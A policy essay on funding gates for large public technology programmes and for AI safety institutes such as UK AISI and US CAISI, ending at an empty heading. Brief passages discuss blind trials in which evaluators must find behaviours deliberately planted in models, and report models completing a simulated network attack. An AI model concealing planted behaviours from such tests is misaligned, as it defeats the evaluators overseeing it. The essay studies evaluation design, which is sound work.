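In October 2023 the British government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the country's first exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, with a budget of about £800 million. In August 2024, a month after winning an election, the Labour government shelved the project, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the previous government had announced the money without budgeting for it. By then the university had spent £31 million on a building to house the computer.

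In June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Lock-in may have helped bring the money back, because the building already existed and leaving it empty was embarrassing, but campaigning by the university, Scottish politicians and researchers across the country probably mattered more. The building had cost £31 million, only about 4 per cent of £750 million, and the university had paid for it. That spending could have tipped a close financial decision but not a clear one.

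A more charitable explanation is that the case for the machine had improved. The government had adopted its plan to expand public AI computing in January 2025, and it could start sooner in Edinburgh because the building there was finished. A new comparison of sites would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations, but ministers returned to Edinburgh without one.

The government had published no test that the project failed in 2024 and passed in 2025, so neither the stop nor the revival was a gate decision. Ministers could shelve the machine cheaply because the university had taken the early risk. Next time, universities may wait longer before building or ask for a written guarantee. Guarantees would make future programmes harder to stop, so cancelling without published criteria may increase lock-in.

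### The first phase of the National Cyber Shield

The first tranche of money for Britain's National Cyber Shield may or may not commit the government to funding the rest. HM Treasury announced £60 million on 24 October 2026 without calling it a first instalment, so anyone who read only that announcement could reasonably have taken it for the cost of the whole shield. Four days later, the Budget presented the money as funding for "the first phase" of a shield that will develop defences using AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). techUK uses the same phrase.

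The planned work goes well beyond what £60 million is likely to buy. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, calls it a "generational endeavour" in the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority, wants AI systems first to find weaknesses, later to repair them automatically, and eventually to detect and contain break-ins, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The centre will begin with government networks and critical industries, then move to products that companies can sell widely. GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, aims to have the capability working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. It would cover energy, water,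 healthcare, transport and finance.

None of these announcements and reports gives a cost for a later phase, an end date for the first, or a result that would stop the programme. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, adds that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight. Oversight adds to the cost, because the people who check an agent's repairs need salaries.

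The government may have unpublished estimates, and it may soon publish some. Its National Cyber Action Plan was due by the end of 2025, and officials now hope to release it on 9 December 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). If the plan includes cost estimates for the later phases, this criticism will be much weaker.

If the £60 million covered one year and spending stayed at that level for GCHQ's five years, the shield would cost £300 million. Spending would probably rise, since repairing live systems in five industries is harder than scanning them for faults. NISTA's independent reviews could apply if the Treasury treats the shield as a single programme costing more than £1 billion, but normally would not if it treats the first phase as a separate £60 million project. Splitting a programme into phases can therefore limit the risk but also remove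 the independent review.

Some of the spending will not lock the government in. A challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies will receive £25 million of the £60 million (42 per cent). The winners will want a second round, but the government can refuse without breaking a contract. Scanning is also easy to stop, because a water company can go back to its own scanner. But if the company came to rely on the shield's agents for automatic repair and stopped employing people to do the work, ending the programme could leave its network exposed.

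The best time for a serious decision is therefore before agents start changing live systems. One would fit naturally there in the NCSC's planned sequence, although the government has not said who would decide. The government cannot fairly be expected to give an exact price now for a system that nobody has built, and £60 million is a reasonable amount to spend on finding out. But it has already set a five-year target for the finished capability, which will make it awkward to announce after the first phase that the idea doesn't work.

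### The marks of a ceremonial gate

A gate is ceremonial if the programme would pass it whatever the results. It adds only delay and a certificate, as in the example where every project passed. A programme can pass either an honest gate or a ceremonial one, so outsiders have to look at how the government set up the decision to tell which it was. The table applies three marks of an honest gate to the collider, the Edinburgh computer and the shield.

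| Mark of an honest gate | Super Collider | Edinburgh computer | National Cyber Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cost for the whole programme | Yes, but it more than doubled | Yes, but ministers said no budget stood behind it | Not in the Budget announcements |
| Stop criteria fixed beforehand | None that Congress applied | None that ministers cited | None announced |
| Decision-maker who did not approve the start | Partly, because many House members were new | Yes for the 2024 stop | Nobody named |

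If a government publishes a cost for the whole programme, ministers who approve the first tranche have to defend the total. The published cost should start as a range, because a single figure would imply more precision than the estimate has. Suppliers may treat the top of the range as the budget, but that seems a smaller risk than a total that nobody has to defend, especially if the government publishes each later revision next to the original range.

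Experiments support setting stop criteria in advance. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to make people less committed to a failing choice. One method that worked was to set a minimum target in advance, with a change of course if results fell short. Judging people on how well they made the decision, rather than on how it turned out, also helped. The target should be public, so that outsiders can judge whether it is too easy.

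Studies of real organisations also support using a new decision-maker. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997) and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers left, presumably because their replacements had less to defend. Newcomers can have the opposite bias, however, since a new government may enjoy cancelling its opponents' projects. The speed of the Edinburgh decision suggests that ministers did not spend long weighing the machine's merits. An official who outlasts elections and had no part in the original approval may be a better choice than a new minister.

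The fourth mark is a record of refusals by the body that runs the gate, which a new body cannot have yet. Germany's cyber research agency, the Cyberagentur, shows how hard such a record is to interpret. In the agency's *Small inquiry*, Christian Hummert defends its "tough interim decisions" to drop research approaches that don't work. The agency also says it has never ended a complete programme and presents this as proof of good management.

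The agency had cancelled none of the six projects it had finished, which might be due to chance, and 14 research programmes were still running. If one programme in five deserved to stop and the gates caught every one, there would be a 26 per cent chance of no cancellations among six. The chance of none among 20 would be about 1 per cent, so that record would suggest that the agency either chose its programmes exceptionally well or never seriously considered stopping one. Dropping weak teams within a programme controls the quality of the research, but it doesn't test whether the government should be paying for the programme. A gatekeeper's record would be more informative if it also listed the programmes the gatekeeper had shrunk or sent back, and those whose teams withdrew before the decision.

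## What do earlier public technology programmes show?

The US government has paid for new technology in several ways, and on a much larger scale than AISI or CAISI. Project Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA. Through the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, NASA paid companies to develop rockets and spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Operation Warp Speed financed Covid-19 vaccines, and the CHIPS Act subsidises semiconductor factories.

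| Programme | First figure and later cost | How the money came | Who checked | What ended early | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $7 billion inside NASA and $20 billion in public; cost $25.8 billion | Yearly votes, rising very fast at first | White House budget office and congressional committees | Nova rocket and the last three landings | A crew lands and returns before 1970 |
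| Human Genome Project | $3 billion; cost $2.7 billion in 1991 prices | Yearly votes, with pilots before full-scale work | Advisory committees and rival laboratories | Funding for some pilot laboratories | Published coverage and accuracy |
| COTS | $500 million; paid companies about $716 million | Fixed payments for milestones | NASA and private investors | One company's agreement | A cargo ship reaches the station |
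| Warp Speed | Almost $10 billion; at least $19 billion by March 2021 | Trials, factories and purchases in parallel | Drug regulator and independent trial boards | Vaccines that failed or came too late | The regulator authorises a vaccine |
| CHIPS Act | $39 billion for factories; final cost unknown | Grants paid against project milestones | Commerce Department | Intel's milestones | None for the whole programme |

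The five programmes are not a fair sample, because people remember successes such as Apollo and don't recommend failures such as the Superconducting Super Collider as models. The programmes can show how a funding method works and where it fails, but not how often it succeeds.

### Apollo: a raised estimate and early money

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. Cost estimates already ranged from $7 billion to $38 billion. The low figure came from a NASA staff group that reported in February 1961. Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager, recalls in NASA's *Project Apollo* that the group left out the Gemini flights, which practised the necessary manoeuvres in Earth orbit, and allowed too little for facilities and operations. The high figure came from President Eisenhower's science adviser,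 who told the cabinet in December 1960 that a landing might cost between $26 billion and $38 billion.

James Webb, NASA's new administrator, chose a figure in between, though accounts differ on how he reached it. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, quotes a NASA symposium paper in which managers padded the $7 billion to between $10 billion and $12 billion before showing it to Webb. Within hours he raised it to $20 billion, calling the change an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* repeats a version from Piers Bizony's book about Webb, in which the staff estimate rose from $10 billion to $13 billion before Webb gave Congress a figure above $20 billion. In both versions, he added at least half to his staff's estimate.

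Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, though that total is partly a reconstruction. NASA reported $25.4 billion to Congress in 1973, and Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* quotes notes from a meeting on the programme's cost that record complaints of discrepancies of 15 to 20 per cent.

Apollo cost 29 per cent more than Webb's $20 billion estimate and almost four times the staff estimate. The comparison with Webb's figure is rough, since his estimate ran to the end of the 1960s and the total includes landings up to 1972. The low end of the outside committee's range was almost exactly right. One case proves little, but Webb had in effect done a crude reference class forecast, and it was much more accurate than his staff's list of parts. The weakness of his method is that nobody could check it, and if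 every agency head added half by instinct, legislators would soon learn to cut a third from their estimates.

Kennedy began with something like a first tranche. In March 1961 NASA asked for an extra $200 million. Kennedy approved about $126 million, nearly all of it for rockets, and put off the decision on a new spacecraft. Nine weeks later, after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit, he asked Congress for the whole programme.

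In Webb (1969), *Interview I*, Webb said Kennedy had never treated the first step as a commitment to the rest, and that a programme paid for by annual votes could not work that way. But earlier he seems to have wanted more certainty. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he tried without much success to tie the presidency and Congress to a long-term obligation, and used Apollo's money to build a powerful constituency for NASA. The number of contractor employees on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. This constituency probably protected Apollo better than a long-term commitment would have.

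NASA's annual budget grew from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, and spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society credits this early funding with helping to keep the programme on schedule. In late 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed programme, wanted more than $400 million extra to stop the schedule slipping, but NASA's administrator, James Webb, refused to ask for it. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the extra money would probably have made no difference, because the lunar module's designers were stuck on technical problems and it was not ready until the summer of 1969. Holmes's successor, George Mueller, saved time by cutting tests, and NASA flew two uncrewed Saturn V flights instead of the planned six.

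Outsiders checked Apollo's figures. In November 1962 the White House budget office put the programme's cost through 1967 at $16.4 billion and set out four options for speeding it up. By March 1963, when Webb asked Congress for 54 per cent more than he had a year earlier, estimates of the total had reached $20 billion to $40 billion, and he met serious resistance for the first time, as Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts. But no rule set a cost or delay that would end the programme. Apollo stopped after reaching its goal, when NASA told Congress that the programme needed no money for fiscal 1974.

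### The Human Genome Project: pilots and published targets

The genome project began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years. It finished in 2003, two years early, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024). NHGRI, the American institute that led the work, considers $3 billion roughly right as the final cost, but says precise accounting was difficult across so many countries.

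The Human Genome Project exceeded its $3 billion budget in the prices of the day but not in 1991 prices. The yearly American figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, 24 per cent over budget. In 1991 prices the cost was $2.7 billion, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, or 10 per cent under. The second comparison is fairer if the planners meant constant prices, as they probably did for a 15-year plan. Neither figure includes foreign money, such as the Wellcome Trust's support for the British laboratory that sequenced about a third of the genome.

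Spending on the Human Genome Project followed the reverse of Apollo's pattern. The United States spent $87 million on it in 1990 and $437 million in 2003, and more than half of the total was spent in the last five years. Researchers used the early years to map the genome, practise on simpler organisms such as yeast, and make sequencing cheaper. In 1996 the National Human Genome Research Institute paid several laboratories to run pilot projects in large-scale human sequencing, and in 1999 it concentrated its money on three of them. Officials therefore learned which laboratories could do the work, and at what price, before most of the budget was spent.

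The Human Genome Project also published numerical targets and revised them every few years. Its 1998 plan called for laboratories to sequence 500 million letters of DNA a year for less than 25 cents per letter. By late 2002 they were sequencing more than 1.4 billion a year for less than 9 cents per letter, as Francis Collins, Michael Morgan and Aristides Patrinos reported in *The Human Genome Project: Lessons from Large-Scale Biology* (2003). Laboratories also checked samples of one another's sequences for errors.

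Pilots and targets may not fully explain the Human Genome Project's success. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project, and the public laboratories sped up their work. Sequencing technology was also improving for everyone.

The project also benefited from an agreed definition of "finished", which was to sequence 95 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome at 99.99 per cent accuracy. The laboratories delivered 99 per cent. About 8 per cent of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not handle, remained unread until 2022, but the agreed definition allowed the project to end without anyone accusing it of giving up.

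### COTS: payment on results, and a company that dropped out

In August 2006 NASA signed agreements with SpaceX for $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler for $207 million. Each agreement listed milestones and a fixed payment for each one. SpaceX had 22 milestones, from design reviews to a demonstration flight.

Some milestones were financial. Rocketplane Kistler had to raise several hundred million dollars from private investors by a set date and did not. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, after 14 months, having paid the company $32 million. It used the unspent money to fund another company, Orbital Sciences, for $170 million. By comparison, the Pentagon programmes that ended recently had lasted more than five years.

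This gate worked partly because NASA's own staff did not judge the result. It depended on whether investors put in the money, so no programme manager could describe a shortfall as satisfactory progress. NASA could also spend the money elsewhere, so stopping one supplier did not mean admitting that the whole programme had failed.

Even with milestone payments, the programme ran late and exceeded its original budget. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013, both more than two years late. NASA added milestones, with more money attached, to reduce the risk of failure, and eventually paid the three companies about $716 million, up from the original $500 million. In December 2008, before either surviving company had flown a cargo ship, NASA also signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for 20 delivery flights. It would pay for each delivery separately, but it made the commitment early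 because the Space Shuttle was about to retire and it needed replacements.

COTS also produced a much-quoted cost comparison. In 2010 NASA used a statistical cost model to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost to develop. The estimate was $3,977 million under NASA's traditional methods and $1,695 million under a more commercial approach, according to NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). (The second figure looks like an error, possibly two swapped digits, because its parts add up to about $1,659 million, the total in NASA's own breakdown.) SpaceX's actual cost was just over $300 million, according to Musk in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, so traditional development appeared to cost 13 times as much.

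NASA's revision removed most of that gap. Its staff visited SpaceX and found errors in their inputs to the model, such as structural weight counted as electronics. The corrected estimates were $1,383 million for a traditional contract, in which the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee, and $443 million for a fixed-price one. The traditional estimate includes $483 million for the fee, programme support and contingency, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without those items, the traditional estimate is $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one.

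Without the two test rockets, the $443 million comes to $300 million for development, almost exactly Musk's figure. NASA changed the inputs after discussing its first results with SpaceX, which makes the match less impressive. According to a separate NASA presentation, the model's database also held no commercial projects.

The assumptions behind the cheaper estimate are more useful for designing a budget. In descending order of weight, NASA's analysts assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, disciplined early studies, and a fixed commitment of funds instead of annual ones. The estimate therefore reflects how much the analysts believed oversight raises costs, and doesn't prove that it does. They gave the change from annual funding the least weight, which is mildly encouraging for staged budgets.

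A cheap rocket can still lead to later costs. NASA also intended to use the cargo rockets for scientific missions, but GAO found that the agency had no detailed estimate of the time and money needed to fix technical problems first.

### Operation Warp Speed: paying for failures to save time

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Vaccine makers normally test a product in stages and build a factory only when the trials look promising. The government instead paid for large trials, factory capacity and doses at the same time, knowing that it would have to throw some of the doses away.

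It backed six main candidates that used three different technologies. Suppose each had a 30 per cent chance of working. One candidate alone would fail 70 per cent of the time, but if the failures were independent, the chance that at least one of six would work is:

*1 − 0.7⁶ = 88 per cent*

On average, about four of the six vaccines would fail. Paying for several vaccines it would never use would have given the government a much better chance of having one in the first year. Using different technologies made it less likely that a single problem would cause them all to fail.

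The regulator authorised two vaccines in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. By the end of January, according to GAO, the government had received 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original target. The cost had grown from almost $10 billion to at least $19 billion by March, according to CBO.

The government reserved space in a Baltimore factory that then contaminated vaccine ingredients, and congressional investigators reported in 2022 that material for nearly 400 million doses had been wasted there. But on Jones's figures, the pandemic was costing the United States roughly 4 per cent of GDP, or about $70 billion a month. If the programme ended those losses even a month sooner, it paid for itself several times over.

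Pfizer did not need the government to take the early risk. It paid to develop its vaccine itself and accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only once the regulator had authorised the vaccine and the doses had arrived.

Operation Warp Speed spent money before it had results, but it kept the most important check on vaccines. The drug regulator had published a minimum standard of 50 per cent effectiveness, independent boards monitored the trials, and a vaccine that failed would not have reached patients however much the government had spent on it.

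### The CHIPS Act: milestones that a later deal removed

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States. The Commerce Department negotiated each grant separately and agreed to pay companies as they reached construction and production milestones. The arrangement worked reasonably well while the department was still negotiating. When Samsung scaled back its plans for Texas, for example, the department cut the company's proposed grant from $6.4 billion to about $4.7 billion.

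In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, and by January 2025 it had paid $2.2 billion. Intel was losing money and had delayed its largest new site, in Ohio, until at least 2030. Under the original terms, Intel would have had to wait for much of the remaining money.

In August 2025 Intel and the Trump administration agreed on new terms, under which the government would put in $8.9 billion in return for 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10 per cent of the company. The money consisted of the $5.7 billion still unpaid and $3.2 billion from a related programme for secure military chips. Intel got the $5.7 billion at once. It told investors that the new terms removed the earlier project milestones and required it to show only that it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible projects.

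The milestones were meant for a supplier that was running late, but the government dropped them when Intel fell behind. Intel was the only American company trying to make the most advanced chips for other firms, and the government could not credibly threaten to let it fail. There is still a reasonable defence of the deal. Under the original grant the taxpayer would have owned nothing, and shares can rise in value. The government may also have judged that a weak Intel was a bigger danger than a late factory.

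The same department withdrew $7.4 billion that month from Natcast, the non-profit that ran the Act's main research centre, saying the previous administration had set it up unlawfully. That decision did not depend on a technical milestone either. In both cases a new government changed the terms, and a contract can make such a change expensive but cannot prevent it.

### Testing is a service

Evaluating AI models is continuing work because each new model needs testing, whereas Apollo, the genome project and Warp Speed each reached a point at which the main job was done. The closest parallel among the five programmes came after COTS, when NASA began paying companies for regular deliveries to the space station.

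NASA paid for each delivery and kept two suppliers, and both practices carry over to AI safety testing. Orbital's rocket exploded in October 2014 and SpaceX's in June 2015, but the station kept receiving cargo. A government with two independent teams testing the same model would have similar protection if one failed, and could also learn from their disagreements.

The financing milestone transfers less well to AI testing. Investors backed SpaceX because it could sell launches to satellite companies. The obvious private customers for AI tests are the developers, so a supplier's success in attracting private money might show only that the companies it tests like its work.

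Apollo's early surge of money is also a doubtful model for AI testing. NASA's own workforce grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and an existing aerospace industry supplied most of the programme's other workers. CAISI and AISI both need specialists whom richer employers are already competing to hire. As with the lunar module, more money may not remove this constraint quickly.

### Secure facilities are construction

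A secure building for testing AI models resembles Apollo's launch sites or a chip factory in that most of the money is spent before the building is useful, and the government can say in advance what the building has to do. NASA spent more than $2.2 billion on expanding its facilities in the 1960s, 90 per cent of it before 1966.

Facilities like these still go over budget, partly because they have to fit equipment that designers are still changing. The Saturn rocket went through four versions in about a year while planners were trying to price its buildings, according to American Spacecraft's *Funding the Project*. The estimate for its main launch complex rose from about $400 million in 1962 to $482 million a year later, and a House subcommittee demanded an explanation, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. A secure AI facility would have the same problem, since nobody knows what hardware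 the models of 2029 will need.

Evidence about construction, including the finding that independent estimates catch missing costs, is therefore the most directly relevant to these buildings. The Intel case suggests that if a single company owned the only facility secure enough for government tests, the government would find it hard to withhold a payment.

### Alignment research has no finish line

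The Human Genome Project, which IFP cites in its interpretability proposal, used methods worth copying, but interpretability is a different kind of problem. In 1990 nobody could sequence DNA cheaply, but planners knew that the genome had about three billion letters, so they could divide the work by chromosome, set a price per letter and measure progress as a percentage. Interpretability researchers have no comparable count of what there is to understand in a model, and the models keep changing.

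Pilots are still useful when a programme has no defined end point. An agency could pay several groups to try different approaches for two years, then put most of its money into a few. However, it would have to choose without a test that everyone accepts, which also makes Operation Warp Speed hard to copy. Backing six approaches in parallel is a good way to deal with uncertainty when a trial can show which works best. But if two alignment methods both look good on current models, and the worry is that they will fail on much more capable ones, no trial can settle the choice. The agency may end up funding all six indefinitely, or dropping the ones with the worst publicity.

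Numerical targets can help with parts of AI safety work. For example, funders could count how often a team finds hidden behaviours that another team has deliberately trained into a model. But a good score on planted problems would not show that the team could find problems nobody had planted. The genome project did not have this difficulty, because a sequence that met the target was what people wanted.

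### "A Manhattan Project for AI safety"

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, argued in Politico in 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for nearly the opposite purpose, to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

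The Manhattan Project had spent about $2 billion on building an atomic bomb by the end of 1945. Like Operation Warp Speed, it pursued several technical routes at once, including different ways of separating uranium, and it built huge factories before anyone knew which methods would work. It also had a clear test of completion, the detonation of a bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

That test is the first reason the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for alignment research. The second is that the government controlled the material, the factories and most of the relevant experts. Today private companies own the models and outspend the public testers many times over, so a government project would have to either take over their work or depend on their cooperation. The third is that most members of Congress voted for the project's money without knowing what it was for. That kept the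 project secret, but it is a bad precedent for research whose main product is evidence that other people have to trust.

The name is also misleading because the Manhattan Project created a dangerous technology, and controlling it was not part of the job. Some of its scientists pressed for international control from 1945, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, helped draft an American plan for it in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States put to the United Nations. The comparison does fit classified work, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. That work needs cleared staff and guarded buildings, and only a government can supply both.

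### "A CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has been another popular model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its members pay yearly contributions according to their national income. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, considers a joint AI safety project partly inspired by such laboratories. Politicians have used the comparison more loosely. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a plan that included €20 billion for very large AI computing centres to a CERN for AI. Those centres are for training models, and safety research is at most one possible use.

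Countries share CERN because physicists need one enormous machine that no single university, and few countries, could afford. The machine lasts for decades. The Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, runs in a tunnel that CERN dug in the 1980s for its predecessor. But AI chips are out of date within a few years, and several companies already own more of them than a new laboratory could buy. Safety researchers mostly lack access to the newest models, and a laboratory with its own computers would not solve that. Ho and colleagues add that a joint project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models.

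CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. Open publication suits general interpretability research, which benefits from wide checking, but not tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons, because a full account of what the model got right could serve as instructions.

CERN does offer a lesson in how to pay for a large facility. In 1994 its members approved the new collider in two stages, with about a third of the main magnets to be left out at first unless countries outside the organisation contributed enough money. Those contributions arrived, and in 1996 the members agreed to build it in one stage. The plan had set the condition for the larger version in advance, and the smaller one would still have done useful physics. The cost still rose, and in 2001 CERN had to tell its members that the collider would need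 several hundred million Swiss francs more. It called in an outside committee to review its finances. Allied governments that wanted to share one highly secure testing site could use the same kind of staged funding without copying the rest of CERN.

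## How could gates be designed for AI safety research and evaluation?

CERN could set a condition for its larger collider in 1994 and apply it two years later because the planned machine had hardly changed. A condition that a government writes for AI testing may be meaningless after two years. Officials also have few good measures of whether safety work makes anybody safer, and the people who control the money may be embarrassed by the findings.

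### Criteria that go out of date

At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about seven times as long in one budget year. The table shows how much longer tasks would become between the day officials write a criterion and the day they apply it, both at this rate and at IFP's slower rate for software tasks.

| Time between writing and applying | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
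|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 7.2 times |
| Three years | 35 times | 380 times |

Either trend could break well before three years are up, so the last row is not a forecast. But anyone writing a criterion today for 2029 would have to choose 35, 380, or some other guess.

Benchmarks can become obsolete even faster than the table suggests. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that a model had scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Epoch had also corrected the problem set in June, so a gate that relied on the original version would have lost its measure partway through.

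Something similar is happening to safety tests. AISI and CAISI use a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four commercial models had completed the whole attack by July 2026, the strongest in six or seven of ten attempts. If a gate had required the institutes to build a network that no model could fully break into, they would have passed it at first and failed it later, even though their work had not become worse.

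One solution is to write criteria relative to the newest models instead of setting a fixed score. Officials could require the institute to have, in each area of risk, at least one test that no released model passes more than half the time. The Last Ones would now fail that criterion, so the institute would rightly have to build a harder test. The drawback is that someone must decide what counts as a test, and a team that can update its own criteria can also relax them. The reviewers should therefore make the changes and publish the old and new versions together.

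The timing of a gate matters as much as its wording. The Federation of American Scientists memo, one of the few AI safety proposals with a staged design, suggests a five-year authorisation with milestones and a GAO review after three years. But its timetable has construction of the secure facility starting between months 12 and 18, so the government would have committed much of the set-up cost before GAO reported.

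### Results that are hard to measure

Tests, papers and grants are the easiest things to count, but an institute can produce more of each without making anything safer. An institute with a target of 20 assessments a year could assess 20 minor models and skip the one that would take its best people three months.

Speed is a better measure, since a warning is most useful soon after a model appears. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the company hosted the model. Their overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. A gate based on speed alone would encourage more assessments like this one and fewer thorough ones.

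A gate could also count the faults that a developer confirms and fixes. This is closer to what taxpayers want, because somebody acted on the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to CAISI, since AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff by Transformer's count. The companies also choose whom to credit. And if developers make their models safer before testing, the testers will find fewer faults, so a falling count could mean success.

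A delivered test suite can also be worse than it looks. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, so they miss a serious mistake it made on the way. A supplier could deliver 50 such tests and meet a milestone that specified 50 tests.

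The most reliable measure is probably a blind trial, in which the institute has to find dangerous abilities that outsiders have planted. The trial needs enough planted abilities to separate skill from luck. If the pass mark is half, a trial with 20 planted abilities would fail a method that finds 60 per cent on average about one time in eight, and would pass a method that finds 40 per cent about one time in four. With 100, both errors fall below 3 per cent. Training 100 models with one planted ability each costs much more than training 20, so a government may have to settle for a less reliable gate or plant several abilities in each model.

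### Control of the findings: CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign as head of CAISI, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

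Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In August, a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Department cited reports that the White House had ousted both men (Khanna, 2026). MeriTalk and AP describe Fall's departure as a resignation. The evidence that Burns lost his job for political reasons is fairly strong, but the evidence that Fall did is thin.

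The government has never publicly explained the halt in detail. The people quoted by the Hindustan Times said it would last while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI security. Asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In November the White House again did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

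Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would help attackers. That risk would justify withholding particular details or delaying a report until a developer had fixed the fault, but it would not obviously justify a general halt or the removal of a notice that listed only which companies had agreed to testing.

Some reports still came out during the halt. NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both models are Chinese, but it isn't clear whether officials were blocking only reports on American models, because Khanna complained that the centre was also refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

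By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the findings to please the companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

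CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million throughout, while officials controlled the centre through appointments and publication. Secure funding would therefore not have protected it. A gate on its budget would have given the same officials another, less visible means of control, because a missed criterion attracts less attention than a dismissal.

Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would at least insulate it from political influence. A law makes interference easier to see and challenge, but someone still has to enforce it, and the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office is a discouraging precedent. The office is legally required to publish its annual reports online, but it recently moved them behind a login for Defense Department cardholders, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said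 that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The Defense Secretary had already ordered cuts that removed about 74 per cent of the office's staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget.

### Which money to gate

The simplest way to limit a gatekeeper's power over findings is to gate only buildings and the largest computing purchases, and to guarantee the money for staff. Specialists with better offers elsewhere won't wait to learn whether they passed a review. Testing also has no natural end point, and stopping a building project early saves the most money. The Federation of American Scientists memo has a similar split between permanent authorisation for core functions and periodic renewal for particular projects.

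Staff are most of the cost, as in IFP's estimate, so gating only buildings would leave most of the money without a decision point. An institute with secure funding can also become complacent. Regular published reviews, with the power to replace the leadership, seem a better way to prevent complacency than threatening everyone's salary, although they would be weaker if ministers chose the replacement.

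### Fast gates and delegated authority

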